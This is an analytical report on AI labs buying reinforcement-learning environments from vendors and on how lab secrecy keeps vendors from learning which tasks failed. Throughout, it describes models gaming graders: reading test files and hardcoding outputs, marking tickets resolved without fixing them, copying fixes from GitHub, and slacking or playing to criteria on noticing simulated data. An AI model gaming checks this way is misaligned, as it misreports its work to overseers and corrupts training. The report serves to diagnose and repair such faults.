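# How AI labs' secrecy keeps training-environment vendors from learning which environments failed

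## How labs buy and use training environments, and what vendors get to see

AI labs buy some of their training material from outside vendors. A growing share of it consists of training environments, which simulate work. An environment might contain a copy of a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a company's messaging system, along with tasks for a model and a program that scores the results. Vendors finish most of their work before the lab starts training. Many important faults appear only after that, on the lab's machines, which the vendor cannot inspect.

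In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells a lab 500 coding tasks. Each task asks a model to repair a bug, and a set of tests checks the repair. The vendor's engineers have solved every task by hand, run a public model on the batch a few times, and found no problems. When the lab trains a new model on the tasks, the model learns to cheat on 60 of them by reading the test files and writing code that returns the expected answers for those inputs only. The tests pass even though the bugs remain. After some days, a researcher notices, drops the 60 tasks, begins to doubt the rest, and orders only 200 for the next quarter. The vendor learns only that the order is smaller. It can't tell whether the cause was the price, a change in the lab's research or the tasks themselves, so it delivers the next 200 with tests of the same design.

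### Training a model on tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The environment is the software in which the model acts. Vendors often deliver it as a container, a sealed package of operating system, tools and files that runs the same way on any machine. A task is one instruction to the model inside that environment, plus a grader, which may be a set of tests, a program or another model with a list of criteria. Mechanize, a vendor of software engineering tasks, compares a task to a take-home assessment for a coding agent.

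Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give a simple example in which the environment is a snapshot of a code repository with some failing tests. The model's task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests to check that they pass. A coding environment like this often has only one task, because setting up a repository takes little work, while a simulated spreadsheet program can have hundreds.

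A rollout is one attempt at a task, and the pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader scores as successful. Widely used algorithms such as GRPO train a model by comparing its rollouts of the same task. Suppose a model makes 64 rollouts and the grader passes 16, a pass rate of 25%. In the simplest version, each rollout gets an "advantage" equal to its score minus the average score, so a pass gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why labs care about difficulty.

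Suppose 12 of the 16 passing rollouts copied the expected answers from the test file. They receive the same 0.75 as the four that repaired the bug. The algorithm uses only the scores, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement on this task goes to copying. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. A particular way of doing it, such as copying from that test file, is called an exploit.

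To find out which of the 16 were real, somebody has to read the trajectories, the full records of what the model wrote, did and saw in each rollout. *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, by Auriel, a practitioner who has worked on Google's Gemini models, examines one. An agent had to fix an error in a Python library that rejected variable names containing a forward slash, and it was told not to modify the tests. The record runs to 185 messages and ends with a summary in which the agent reports that the error is gone. The agent's own tests pass, but the reference tests fail. If the grader had relied on the agent's tests, this rollout would have counted as a success, and the pass rate would not have revealed the mistake.

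### The life of an environment

No lab has published its full buying procedure. Interviews, vendors' statements and job advertisements show the usual stages, but some of what a vendor sees after delivery has to be inferred.

| Stage | What the lab sees | What the vendor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Its training goals and the weak points of its models | A specification: domain, format, number of tasks, price |
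| Samples | A few tasks, and how its own models do on them | How models open to the vendor do on them; comments, if a researcher writes any |
| Acceptance checks | Whether the software runs, whether the grader works, pass rates | Acceptance or rejection, perhaps with comments |
| Training | Every trajectory, pass rates over time, exploits | Nothing, unless the lab passes it on |
| Reuse in supervised training | Which trajectories it kept and which models learned from them | Nothing, unless the lab passes it on |
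| Retirement | Why it dropped the task | The next order |

Labs ask vendors for different things. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the large vendor Mercor, described the main requests in a talk that Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Most often, a customer likes a certain type of task, such as legal work, and pays per task for more. Some frontier labs, those with the most capable models, might buy 50,000 tasks a month. Younger labs lean towards finished datasets that Mercor sells to several customers. The industry blogger seanzcai wrote in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* in January 2026 that some labs have their own environments and ask vendors only for containers filled to the lab's specification with tool calls, criteria and scoring functions. These vendors may never have run the full system in which their tasks will fail.

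Careful vendors test environments before delivering them. Mercor runs ten rollouts of the model it is trying to improve and scores them, then has automated systems and human reviewers check the scores. Labs then apply their own criteria. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, because a task that no rollout solves may be impossible. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Full Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning* includes work on automated pipelines that check an environment's correctness and difficulty before it is used in production training.

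These are small samples for finding exploits. If a model finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, ten rollouts have about a 1% chance of showing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰), and 128 rollouts have about a 12% chance. Training involves many more attempts, and an exploit becomes more common once it has earned a reward. A behaviour that was almost absent when the environment was delivered can therefore dominate by the end of the run.

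*Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on a model trained in 147 environments, describes problems with nearly all of the open-source environments its developers used, including reward hacking, incomplete instructions and missing reference solutions. Those environments were free, and paid ones may well be better. The developers plan to release repaired versions of the popular open-source environments, which would let the original makers see the fixes, but a public release would hardly suit an environment built for one lab's private use.

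Labs tend to reuse the environments they buy. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites for its ChatGPT Agent. A lab buys such a replica once and can use it for later models too. The vendor Mechanize, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumes that each task is reused five times across research and production runs. Labs also keep old trajectories and use them in other stages of training, such as supervised training in which a later model learns to imitate the successful ones. If a trajectory succeeded through a hack, a lab could delete the environment and still teach the exploit to later models.

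Labs stop using tasks once models have little left to learn from them. Barber and Denain report that a lab might discard a task for harder ones when the pass rate reaches around 70%. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a vendor of environments for financial work, estimates that the complexity of these environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). A task can reach a 70% pass rate because a model has mastered it or because a model has hacked it, and the vendor can't tell which from the task's removal.

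### The vendors and what they know about their customers

The fullest public account of this trade comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed nine people on calls and nine more in writing. The interviewees worked at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs", younger companies that train their own models. They consistently said that robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. One neolab researcher called it the minimum, and mentioned models that look up a solution online or find the fix for a bug in later versions of the same code. A founder said that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Each iteration requires someone to find out what was wrong with the previous version.

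The sums are large for small firms. Several interviewees agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Foody gives a wider range for Mercor, from $50 to $10,000 per task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter; one neolab researcher had seen $300,000 to $500,000. A replica website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusivity raises the price further. Mechanize estimates the computing cost of a task over its whole life, including reuse, at $2,400. Mechanize sells expensive tasks and has an interest in that figure, but if it is roughly right, a faulty task usually wastes more of the lab's money on computing than the lab paid for it.

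Barber and Denain asked a founder in an interview how customers use the environments the company builds. The founder could not tell how much labs used them for reinforcement learning and how much to produce model solutions for supervised training, and thought the question would be "pretty hard to answer". A vendor that does not know whether its tasks are used for reinforcement learning is unlikely to know which of them failed there. But this is only one founder, and vendors vary in how much they know. An employee of another startup was confident that reinforcement learning was the main use, and estimated that requests for it were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

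In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new firms selling environments. Almost all had raised only early (seed) investment, employed fewer than 20 people and had one to three customers. Most kept their environments closed and supplied them to labs under exclusive contracts. Such firms have very few sources of feedback. If a firm has only one customer and that customer doesn't report a fault, no other customer is training on the same tasks who might mention it.

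Some vendors have since outgrown this description. Shao reported in October 2026 that Halluminate had nine people and, by Wu's account, four of the top five closed-source US labs as paying customers and annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures. Vendors also try to design environments that prevent reward hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato, a startup that builds simulated offices, checks how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Such checks can stop the exploits a vendor thinks of, but the lab, again, finds out whether they still work once it trains a model against them.

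### How much labs tell their vendors

Some vendors do get guidance from labs. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as often the first customer of new environment companies, and say it gives them exclusive contracts and, in some cases, tips on building environments. They believe that it works with more than a dozen vendors, requires them to use specific sandbox frameworks (the software that isolates and runs an environment) in most domains, and has built a platform for dealing with them. A common framework and a shared platform would make it much easier to send vendors precise reports on individual tasks. But these tips are general advice, and a vendor can get plenty of them without learning that a particular task's grader is flawed.

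Anthropic's job advertisements confirm regular contact with vendors. The person hired as *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* would be responsible for technical relationships with data vendors, including evaluating data quality and reward design, and should be comfortable "iterating quickly on feedback". The full-stack engineer would build interfaces through which vendors "create, submit, and iterate on" environments, and workflows for researchers to browse, grade and comment on them. The projects listed for *Software Engineer, RL Data* include bringing in a new vendor and fixing "the rough edges they hit". Vendors who iterate through such a platform presumably receive some feedback.

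Anthropic's job advertisements don't establish what vendors learn about training. In the full-stack advertisement, the dashboards that catch reward hacks during production training are meant to inform researchers, and Anthropic doesn't mention vendors as users. It also prefers candidates with experience of platforms with role-based access, where each user sees only what their role allows. In another version of the advertisement, Anthropic asks for feedback mechanisms that reveal problems with the reward signal early. This request appears in a passage on collecting data from people, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the feedback would reach vendors, who need it.

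The RL Data advertisement describes a project in which the lab's own engineers strengthen quality checks after a model has found a way around them, so that the checks survive intensive training. This may be the quickest way to rescue a training run, but if the engineers patch a purchased grader without telling the vendor, the vendor never learns of the weakness and builds it into the next batch.

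All of this concerns one lab, and advertisements describe work that a company wants done, which may not exist yet. There is less evidence about the other labs. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more, and report that it is building its own data team. At Google DeepMind, researchers in different teams drive the purchases, so the feedback a vendor gets there probably depends on which researcher it deals with. There are also signs that labs are careful not to reveal their training priorities. Barber and Denain list confidentiality about those priorities among the reasons for building environments in-house. According to Kourabi and Patel, several labs largely stopped buying from the data firm Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it, so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most.

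Foody gives a mixed account of how much vendors learn from labs. He says that Mercor developed much of its technology together with the labs and keeps separate, exclusive teams for critical customers. He also prices tasks by working backwards from the result the customer wants, which requires knowing a fair amount about the customer's aims. But when an audience member asked about quality, he described the ten test rollouts, which are done at Mercor, and mentioned no results coming back from a lab's training. This omission is only weak evidence that labs don't share those results, since he was giving a short talk to potential customers and had reason to be discreet about existing ones.

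Writing from the buyer's side, Auriel W says in *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro* that a faulty environment ruins the training run and the researcher throws the environment away. Her coding example is an agent that hardcodes the expected outputs, collects the full reward and leaves the bug in place. Throwing the environment away protects the next run, but the vendor learns nothing from it. Her post is useful feedback, but it addresses the whole industry and describes classes of fault without naming a vendor or task. The editors who introduce it list further complaints that big labs have about vendors, the first being that vendors do not read trajectories. Vendors can read only the trajectories they have, which for most of them are rollouts of models they can run themselves.

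seanzcai adds that the human-data teams inside labs create friction between researchers and vendors, and that many labs leave data budgets with researchers partly for this reason. Some of those researchers treat purchases as experiments and are glad to be taught by a vendor, so the conversation can be close. But many of the top labs, by the same account, had by January 2026 shifted towards buying raw data because environments from newer vendors stayed so poor. Faced with bad environments, in other words, these labs changed what they bought. (The writer offers paid-for-looking appraisal and improvement work to data companies, and so gains from a low opinion of current quality.)

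Vendors may learn more about failed tasks through informal ties than through any platform. Wu told Shao that researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested their own money in Halluminate, and seanzcai observes that some of the vendors who win contracts most easily are recent ex-researchers. People who know each other this well probably mention broken tasks sometimes, though those conversations aren't public. No lab or vendor appears to have published a figure for how often vendors learn which of their tasks failed, or why.

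Besides secrecy, labs may stay silent because they don't know why an environment failed. Auriel takes around 90 minutes to read ten trajectories. At that speed, reading one trajectory for each of 50,000 tasks, the monthly order that Foody mentions, would take 7,500 hours, or close to four years of full-time work for one person. Labs can have models do much of the reading, and some exploits are obvious at a glance. But a researcher who drops a batch because its scores jumped suspiciously may not know what the exploit was, and so couldn't describe it even to a vendor the lab trusts completely.

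## Why a rejection or a pass rate does not tell a vendor what to repair

When a lab drops a task, the vendor has to work out which part of it to change. The fault may be in the instruction, the grader, the simulated software or the data, and repairing one does not fix the others. Labs can give vendors a rejection, a smaller repeat order, a score for the batch or a pass rate for each task at almost no risk to their secrets, but each of these signals could result from any of several faults.

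### What a vendor needs to know about each fault

| Fault | Least information needed for a repair | Could the vendor find it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable grader | The task, and the wrong work that its grader accepts | Often, but a stronger model finds exploits that a weaker one misses |
| Grader that rejects correct work | A correct solution that failed, or the unstated requirement behind the failure | Yes, if someone who hasn't seen the reference solution tries the task |
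| Impossible task | The missing file, tool, permission or fact | Usually, in the same way |
| Stale or leftover state | The call that returned old data, and the load or earlier rollout that caused it | Only by testing at a similar scale |
| Silent timeout | The call, and the value it returned when it ran out of time | Yes, by slowing calls down on purpose |
| Wrong difficulty | The pass rate of the lab's own model, and the number of rollouts | Only roughly, with public models |
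| Artificial data | The detail that gave the simulation away | Partly, with other models and people who know the work |

Auriel W gives an example of stale state. A sales agent trains on a simulated CRM, the database a company uses to track customers and deals. Under load, a caching bug makes the CRM return data from some minutes earlier. The agent might move a deal to its next stage, read the record back, find the old stage and act on that. Its decision is reasonable given what it read, but the grader marks it down. Over many rollouts, the model learns to send follow-up emails and avoid the deals. An engineer at the vendor who opens the task on a machine under little load will find nothing wrong. To repair it, the engineer would only need to be told that this call returns old records when several hundred sessions run at once.

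In another of her examples, a flawed grader raises the pass rate. A customer support environment rewards the agent when a ticket's status changes from open to resolved, so the agent learns to click "resolve" without fixing the customer's problem. The grader should check the outcome, for instance whether the refund reached the customer's account. The vendor could have caught this before delivery with a script that clicks the button and does nothing else. *Avalon-M1* recommends such checks for every environment, to confirm that doing nothing, or always giving the same answer, scores about zero. In one of its environments, the model had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score.

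Some weak graders look fine to an engineer. Auriel's *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* describes criteria for legal contracts that check for the expected sections and the right length, but not whether the liability clause is enforceable, as a lawyer would. The model learns to write contracts that satisfy the criteria, and the vendor, who wrote the criteria, sees high scores. To find the flaw, the vendor needs one high-scoring contract and a lawyer's objection to it, and could get both without the lab's help by hiring a lawyer.

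How many exploits a vendor finds on its own depends on the model it uses to look for them, and a vendor that uses an older model will approve many tasks that a newer one can hack. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models attack 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark built from open-source Python projects. The attacking model saw the tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and tried to write a wrong patch that would pass. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the correct fix and compared their behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 or 29 tasks did in each of three runs (58%), and 35 did in at least one run. Some differences in behavior are harmless, and the rates fall to 8% and 22% if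 only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report are counted.

Graders that reject correct work are easier to find. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that requires a model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the instruction never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. An engineer who attempts the task without seeing the reference solution will probably fail for the same reason. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used a similar trial to check their repairs of another coding benchmark. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution, worked from the edited instruction, and the edit went into the release only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Most repairs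 for unstated requirements were short additions to the instruction, such as an exact value or a function's signature.

Blind attempts also expose most impossible tasks. *Avalon-M1* found that 982 tasks in TMax-15K, a public set, needed reference programs that the set lacked. In a task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the container lacked a security component, so the test runner skipped a test, which the grader counted as a failure.

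Faults caused by timeouts and leftover state are harder to reproduce. Auriel W mentions environments that return a default value when a call takes too long, which teaches a model that the action always succeeds at once, so it never learns to retry. If an environment doesn't reset fully, a rollout can earn or lose credit for something an earlier rollout did. Some faults depend on the machine. In SWE-Bench Pro, a test tool that chose its own number of parallel workers started up to 128 of them on small test files and crashed. A vendor with smaller machines might never see the crash. The lab's training algorithm treats the resulting zero reward as a real failure. *Avalon-M1* points out that some behaviours trigger crashes more than others, so the model learns to avoid those behaviours.

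Artificial data can raise or lower a model's scores. Auriel, in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, gives the example of a simulated business product full of gibberish email addresses. A model that notices the data is artificial may search the web for the answer, play to the grading criteria or stop making an effort. The first two tend to raise the pass rate, and the last lowers it. Auriel is writing from experience and gives no measurements. The vendor needs to know which detail the model noticed, and the lab can often find it in the model's reasoning text. A public model may not notice the same detail, so the vendor may not find it by testing with one.

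Auriel W also says that if the environment's failure rate is above 5%, the problem is in the harness (her word for the whole environment) and the team should fix that before retraining. She gives no data for the threshold, but it is strict enough to be useful. Each training step for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, so a 5% failure rate would mean about 1,250 bad rollouts per step. Someone has to sort the failures by cause to apply the rule, and only the lab can do that for the rollouts that matter.

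Even inside the lab, it can be unclear whether a failure is an environment error or a training problem. Auriel W lists the reward hack among environment errors. But Auriel's guide to reading trajectories treats a shortcut that the grading criteria missed as a training problem, even though its suggested fixes include stronger criteria. Both labels make sense to a researcher, but if the researcher calls the hack a training problem, nobody may think to tell the vendor who wrote the grader.

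### How often graders are wrong

Audits of public coding tasks give vendors little help in guessing what to repair. Vendors could guess if one fault were far more common than the rest. Several groups have counted the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks (27%) as broken, while experienced engineers identified 249 (34%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post on a separate audit of the whole set, puts unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 tasks (66%), but 223 of these needed only changes to grading files, such as running fewer tests, so the 66% overstates how often the benchmark gave a wrong score.

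In the Dan audit, over-strict tasks outnumbered lenient ones. The tests enforced an unstated requirement in 141 tasks and contradicted the instruction in 15, while 34 tasks had insufficient tests and 22 gave away part of the solution. Another 247 had a defect in the grading setup or the container. *Avalon-M1* found a different mix in environments that were being used for training. Of the 114 environment repositories its developers fixed, 60 had shown the model some form of the reference answer, for instance in error messages, while 34 had misgraded or broken tasks and 49 had failures that ended whole sessions. Training probably explains part of the difference, since it exposes leaks that a reviewer reading the tests would overlook.

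Lenient graders also leave less for a reviewer to notice, because faulty solutions pass. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) checked 20,375 submissions that the programming contest site AtCoder had accepted, and found 589 with bugs that the official tests had missed. *TestJack* (2026), which writes new tests for solutions a benchmark has already accepted, refuted 24 of 42. Comparing the instruction with the official tests was enough for 11 of those, but the other 13 depended on defects in the models' code. A vendor cannot find such defects from the instruction and tests alone, and needs to see what models submit.

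Rajan found the same fault in data that had already trained a model. The developers of an open coding agent had kept trajectories whose patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes. Of these, 169 (19%) behaved differently from the correct fix on inputs the bug report described, and a reviewing model judged 60 (6.9%) plainly wrong. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a table. These tasks are all public, and the ones labs pay for may be better or worse.

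### What the cheap signals leave open

A rejection without reasons could mean that the tasks have any of the faults in the table above, or that the lab has run out of budget. If the lab rejects a whole batch, the vendor doesn't learn which tasks were at fault. The vendor learns even less from a smaller repeat order. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, reports that some labs, including Anthropic, have tried many different startups, so a vendor with sound tasks can lose orders to a competitor the lab is only trying out.

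A batch score is more precise than a rejection, but it can hide many errors when they cancel out. In *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of code written by language models, reviewers repaired the tests and descriptions and then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The number of passes therefore rose by only four, which would move a batch score by about 0.2 percentage points. A vendor whose batch contains both the stale CRM and the careless support grader could likewise receive an ordinary average score.

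For graders that give partial credit, the lab could send the distribution of scores instead, at little extra risk. In the interpreter environment mentioned above, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74, the score for printing "error" every time. *Avalon-M1* treats a large cluster at one exact score as a usual sign of this fault. If a grader only passes or fails, the distribution adds nothing to the pass rate.

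A pass rate per task at least shows the vendor which tasks to examine. But a high rate can mean that the model mastered the task, hacked it, or remembered the answer from earlier training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instruction didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Dan and colleagues report that another model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of them. The original pass rate hadn't distinguished the tasks the model could solve itself from the 114 it couldn't.

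In an invented example, a vendor has sold 200 tasks, of which 20 are exploitable. By the end of training, an exploitable task has a pass rate above 90% with probability 0.8, because the model has usually found the exploit. A sound task reaches that rate with probability 0.3, when the model has learned to do it. If the vendor inspects every task above 90%, it expects to inspect 0.8 × 20 = 16 exploitable tasks and 0.3 × 180 = 54 sound ones. Suppose the lab instead tells the vendor whether it saw an exploit in each task, and these yes-or-no labels correctly mark 90% of exploitable tasks and wrongly mark 5% of sound ones. If the vendor inspects only the marked tasks, it expects to inspect 18 exploitable tasks and 9 sound ones. The table assumes two hours per inspection because Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks.

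| Signal (illustrative) | Tasks to inspect | Exploitable among them | Exploitable tasks missed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Pass rate above 90% | 70 | 16 | 4 | 140 |
| Exploit label | 27 | 18 | 2 | 54 |

The pass rate helps, since 23% of the tasks on the vendor's list are exploitable, compared with 10% of the whole batch. It helps less as the model improves. If 60% of sound tasks end with pass rates above 90%, the list grows to 124 tasks but still has the same 16 faulty ones. Real labels would be worse than the assumed ones, since reviewers disagree. In Rajan's check of training data, a second model agreed with 56 of the first model's 60 wrong fixes and made 32 wrong fixes of its own. But even if labels covered only 70% of exploitable tasks and wrongly included 10% of sound ones, the vendor would have 32 tasks to inspect, 14 of them faulty. With either a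 pass rate or a label, the vendor still has to find the exploit unless the lab describes it in an exploit report.

The assumed gap between 0.8 and 0.3 may be too large. Rajan found that, in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that difference reflected whether the attacking model could pass a task at all, honestly or not. Among passable tasks, the hackable ones had only modestly higher pass rates.

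Low pass rates are just as ambiguous. OpenAI took 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for things that weren't in the instruction, and the remaining faulty tasks had other problems. A vendor who assumed that all 138 tasks were broken would have been wrong about roughly two-fifths of them.

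A pass rate of zero may not mean that a task is impossible, because labs often measure it on few rollouts. If a model solves a sound but hard task 2% of the time, the chance that 64 independent rollouts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. That chance falls to about 8% with 128 rollouts, and it takes 149 to bring it below 5%. If a batch contained 50 such tasks, about 14 would show no success in 64 rollouts, and a vendor who took zero to mean impossible would throw them out. Labs should therefore send the number of rollouts along with the pass rate.

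More rollouts would not settle whether a task that the model keeps failing can be solved. seanzcai writes that a task with no success in 200 attempts can serve as a benchmark but is no use as a training target. That may be right for the current model, but the task could still be solvable and worth keeping for the next one. One founder told Barber and Denain that having another annotator solve the task blind would remove the doubt. The pass rate can't provide that evidence. A vendor who already has a blind solution still needs the pass rate to learn how hard the task is for a model that the vendor can't run.

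*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a labelling scheme that would separate more of these cases. A model reads each trajectory and separately judges whether the agent earned its reward through an exploit and whether the task was fair, meaning consistent and solvable as described. With both labels for each task, a vendor could tell hacked, impossible and hard tasks apart, but would still have to find the exploit or the missing file.

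### When the only signal is commercial

No public study appears to follow one vendor's deliveries to a lab over time, so the evidence on how vendors respond to lost orders comes from their incentives and from public benchmarks, where anyone can compare successive versions.

A vendor can repair the faults it sees, such as crashes, missing files and tests whose results change from run to run, and these repairs are worth making. But an exploited task shows none of these faults and may have the best pass rate in the batch, so the vendor is likely to leave it alone or even use it as a template for new ones.

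Hidden faults spread through shared code. In SWE-Bench Pro, one faulty program for reading test results affected 47 tasks, and one instruction to test a whole repository instead of the relevant part affected 253 tasks. A vendor that reuses its grading code in the next delivery also carries over any hidden fault in it.

The closest public evidence that faults recur across releases comes from leaked solutions. Coding tasks often start from an old version of a repository, and in SWE-bench the container still held later versions that included the fix. Dan and colleagues note that SWE-Bench Pro had the same leak. *Avalon-M1* found it in two more public sets, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, and found the finished code on a branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. Xiaomi, which makes MiMo, describes removing later versions from every task, though it may be describing a different release. Different teams built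 most of these sets, and the original leak was public knowledge, so secrecy can't explain why it recurred. The recurrence does suggest that vendors will repeat faults at least as often when nobody has told them about those faults.

Repairs also miss faults that nobody has pointed out. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, fixed problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0. Rajan found four wrong solutions that version 2 had accepted, and version 2.1 fixed none of the faults that allowed them. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch after the repairs described above. Even after a correct repair, a model may find the solution another way. After *Avalon-M1*'s developers removed the later versions from OpenSWE, the model downloaded the solution from GitHub instead in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored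 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05. A vendor who had made the first repair and then heard only that orders were still falling would have had no reason to check network access.

Information alone doesn't guarantee a repair. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes raising the unsolvable tasks with the benchmark's maintainers and getting no reply. A vendor with a paying customer has more reason to answer.

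Vendors can also respond to a lost order by making their tasks harder, which is easier than making sure the tasks are sound. A post by seanzcai describes large data companies that build an evaluation and then sell data for improving on it. When a leading model already does well, they make the tasks harder so that it seems to have much left to learn, and this works best on buyers who don't know the field. The post names no company, but the incentive is plausible, and the post argues that difficulty alone is easy to add. For example, a vendor can lower a pass rate by removing a necessary requirement from the instruction but still testing for it. This makes the task harder and worse, but a lab that looks only at pass rates may well accept it.

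## What feedback can reveal about a lab, and who might learn it

A lab that explained why it dropped a task would spare the vendor much of this guesswork, but it would also reveal something about its own research. How much it reveals depends on the kind of feedback and on what the reader already knows. Vendors know a good deal because they built the tasks and can run public models on them, and many also work for the lab's competitors.

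### What an informed reader could infer

| What the lab tells the vendor | What a reader could infer | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| It wants 2,000 more tasks in tax accounting | Its model is weak there, and it is working on that | Nothing |
| The pass rate in March and again in June | How good an unreleased model is, and how fast it is improving | Public models' results on the same tasks |
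| An exploit appeared in 3 of 64 rollouts | A detail of the training method, and part of the computing cost | The length of a rollout, and how often the lab repeats each task |
| The model read the test file | How the model behaves, and what the lab checks for | Many such reports, to see what the lab never catches |
| The model's reasoning text | Hidden instructions, internal tools, habits that training rewarded | Enough trajectories to see a pattern |

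A lab reveals its priorities mostly through its orders, which it has to place before there is any feedback to give. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how labs run experiments, find what the model still can't do, and come back for more data to fill the gap. A series of orders is therefore a list of the model's weaknesses. Such lists sometimes become public. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk, recounts an August 2026 Forbes report that Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Feedback on a faulty task adds little to what the order revealed, though it does confirm that the lab is now training on the task, which some vendors don't know.

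Pass rates can give a vendor a precise measure of a lab's progress on an unreleased model. Suppose a lab reports the average pass rate on the same 200 tasks in March and in June, each time from 64 rollouts per task. With 12,800 rollouts, each average has a standard error from chance of at most 0.5/√12,800, or 0.44 percentage points, so the vendor could detect an improvement of two points. The vendor could also run public models on the same tasks to see how the unreleased model compares. Exploits or training on those tasks would distort the comparison. Rounding wouldn't hide the trend, because even if the lab reported only which tasks had pass rates above 70%, the vendor could compare the number of those tasks in March and June.

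Vendors also have a reason to repeat such figures, which could help them sell to the next customer. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a guide in which Mercor reports training a Qwen model on 1,928 tasks and raising its score on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor ran that training itself and was free to publish the result. If the same figures came from a lab's own training, competitors could learn from them how much a batch of that size improves a model.

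The number of rollouts can help a competitor estimate a lab's training costs. Suppose a competitor learns that the lab makes 64 rollouts per task, repeats each task ten times and uses about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per rollout. For 200 tasks, that comes to 128,000 rollouts and 6.4 billion tokens. This covers only one vendor's batch, so the competitor would need similar facts from the lab's other vendors to estimate the total. The 64 may also be the number of rollouts that the training algorithm compares with one another, which would reveal a detail of the lab's training method. A lab can avoid revealing this by measuring the pass rate in a separate test, with a number of rollouts unrelated to its training.

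When a lab describes an exploit to a vendor, the vendor learns that the model tried it and that the lab noticed. The vendor learns little from one such report, since many models read test files when they can, but it can learn more from forty. If all of them concern test files and none concerns solutions found online, the vendor might conclude that the lab doesn't watch its models' network traffic. It might be wrong, because the lab may have blocked the network, but an attacker would consider the guess worth testing.

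Reasoning text is the most revealing kind of feedback. It can quote the lab's hidden instructions, and a competitor with enough of it could train a model to imitate the lab's. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies are accused of doing roughly this with OpenAI's model.

### Trade secrets, security, law and embarrassment

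A lab can mark all of this confidential, but the possible harms from disclosure vary with what is disclosed. A trade secret has value because competitors don't know it. The number of rollouts per task and the mix of domains in a training run might both qualify. US law also requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep the secret, so a lab that shared such details freely with vendors who had no duty of confidence could weaken its legal claim.

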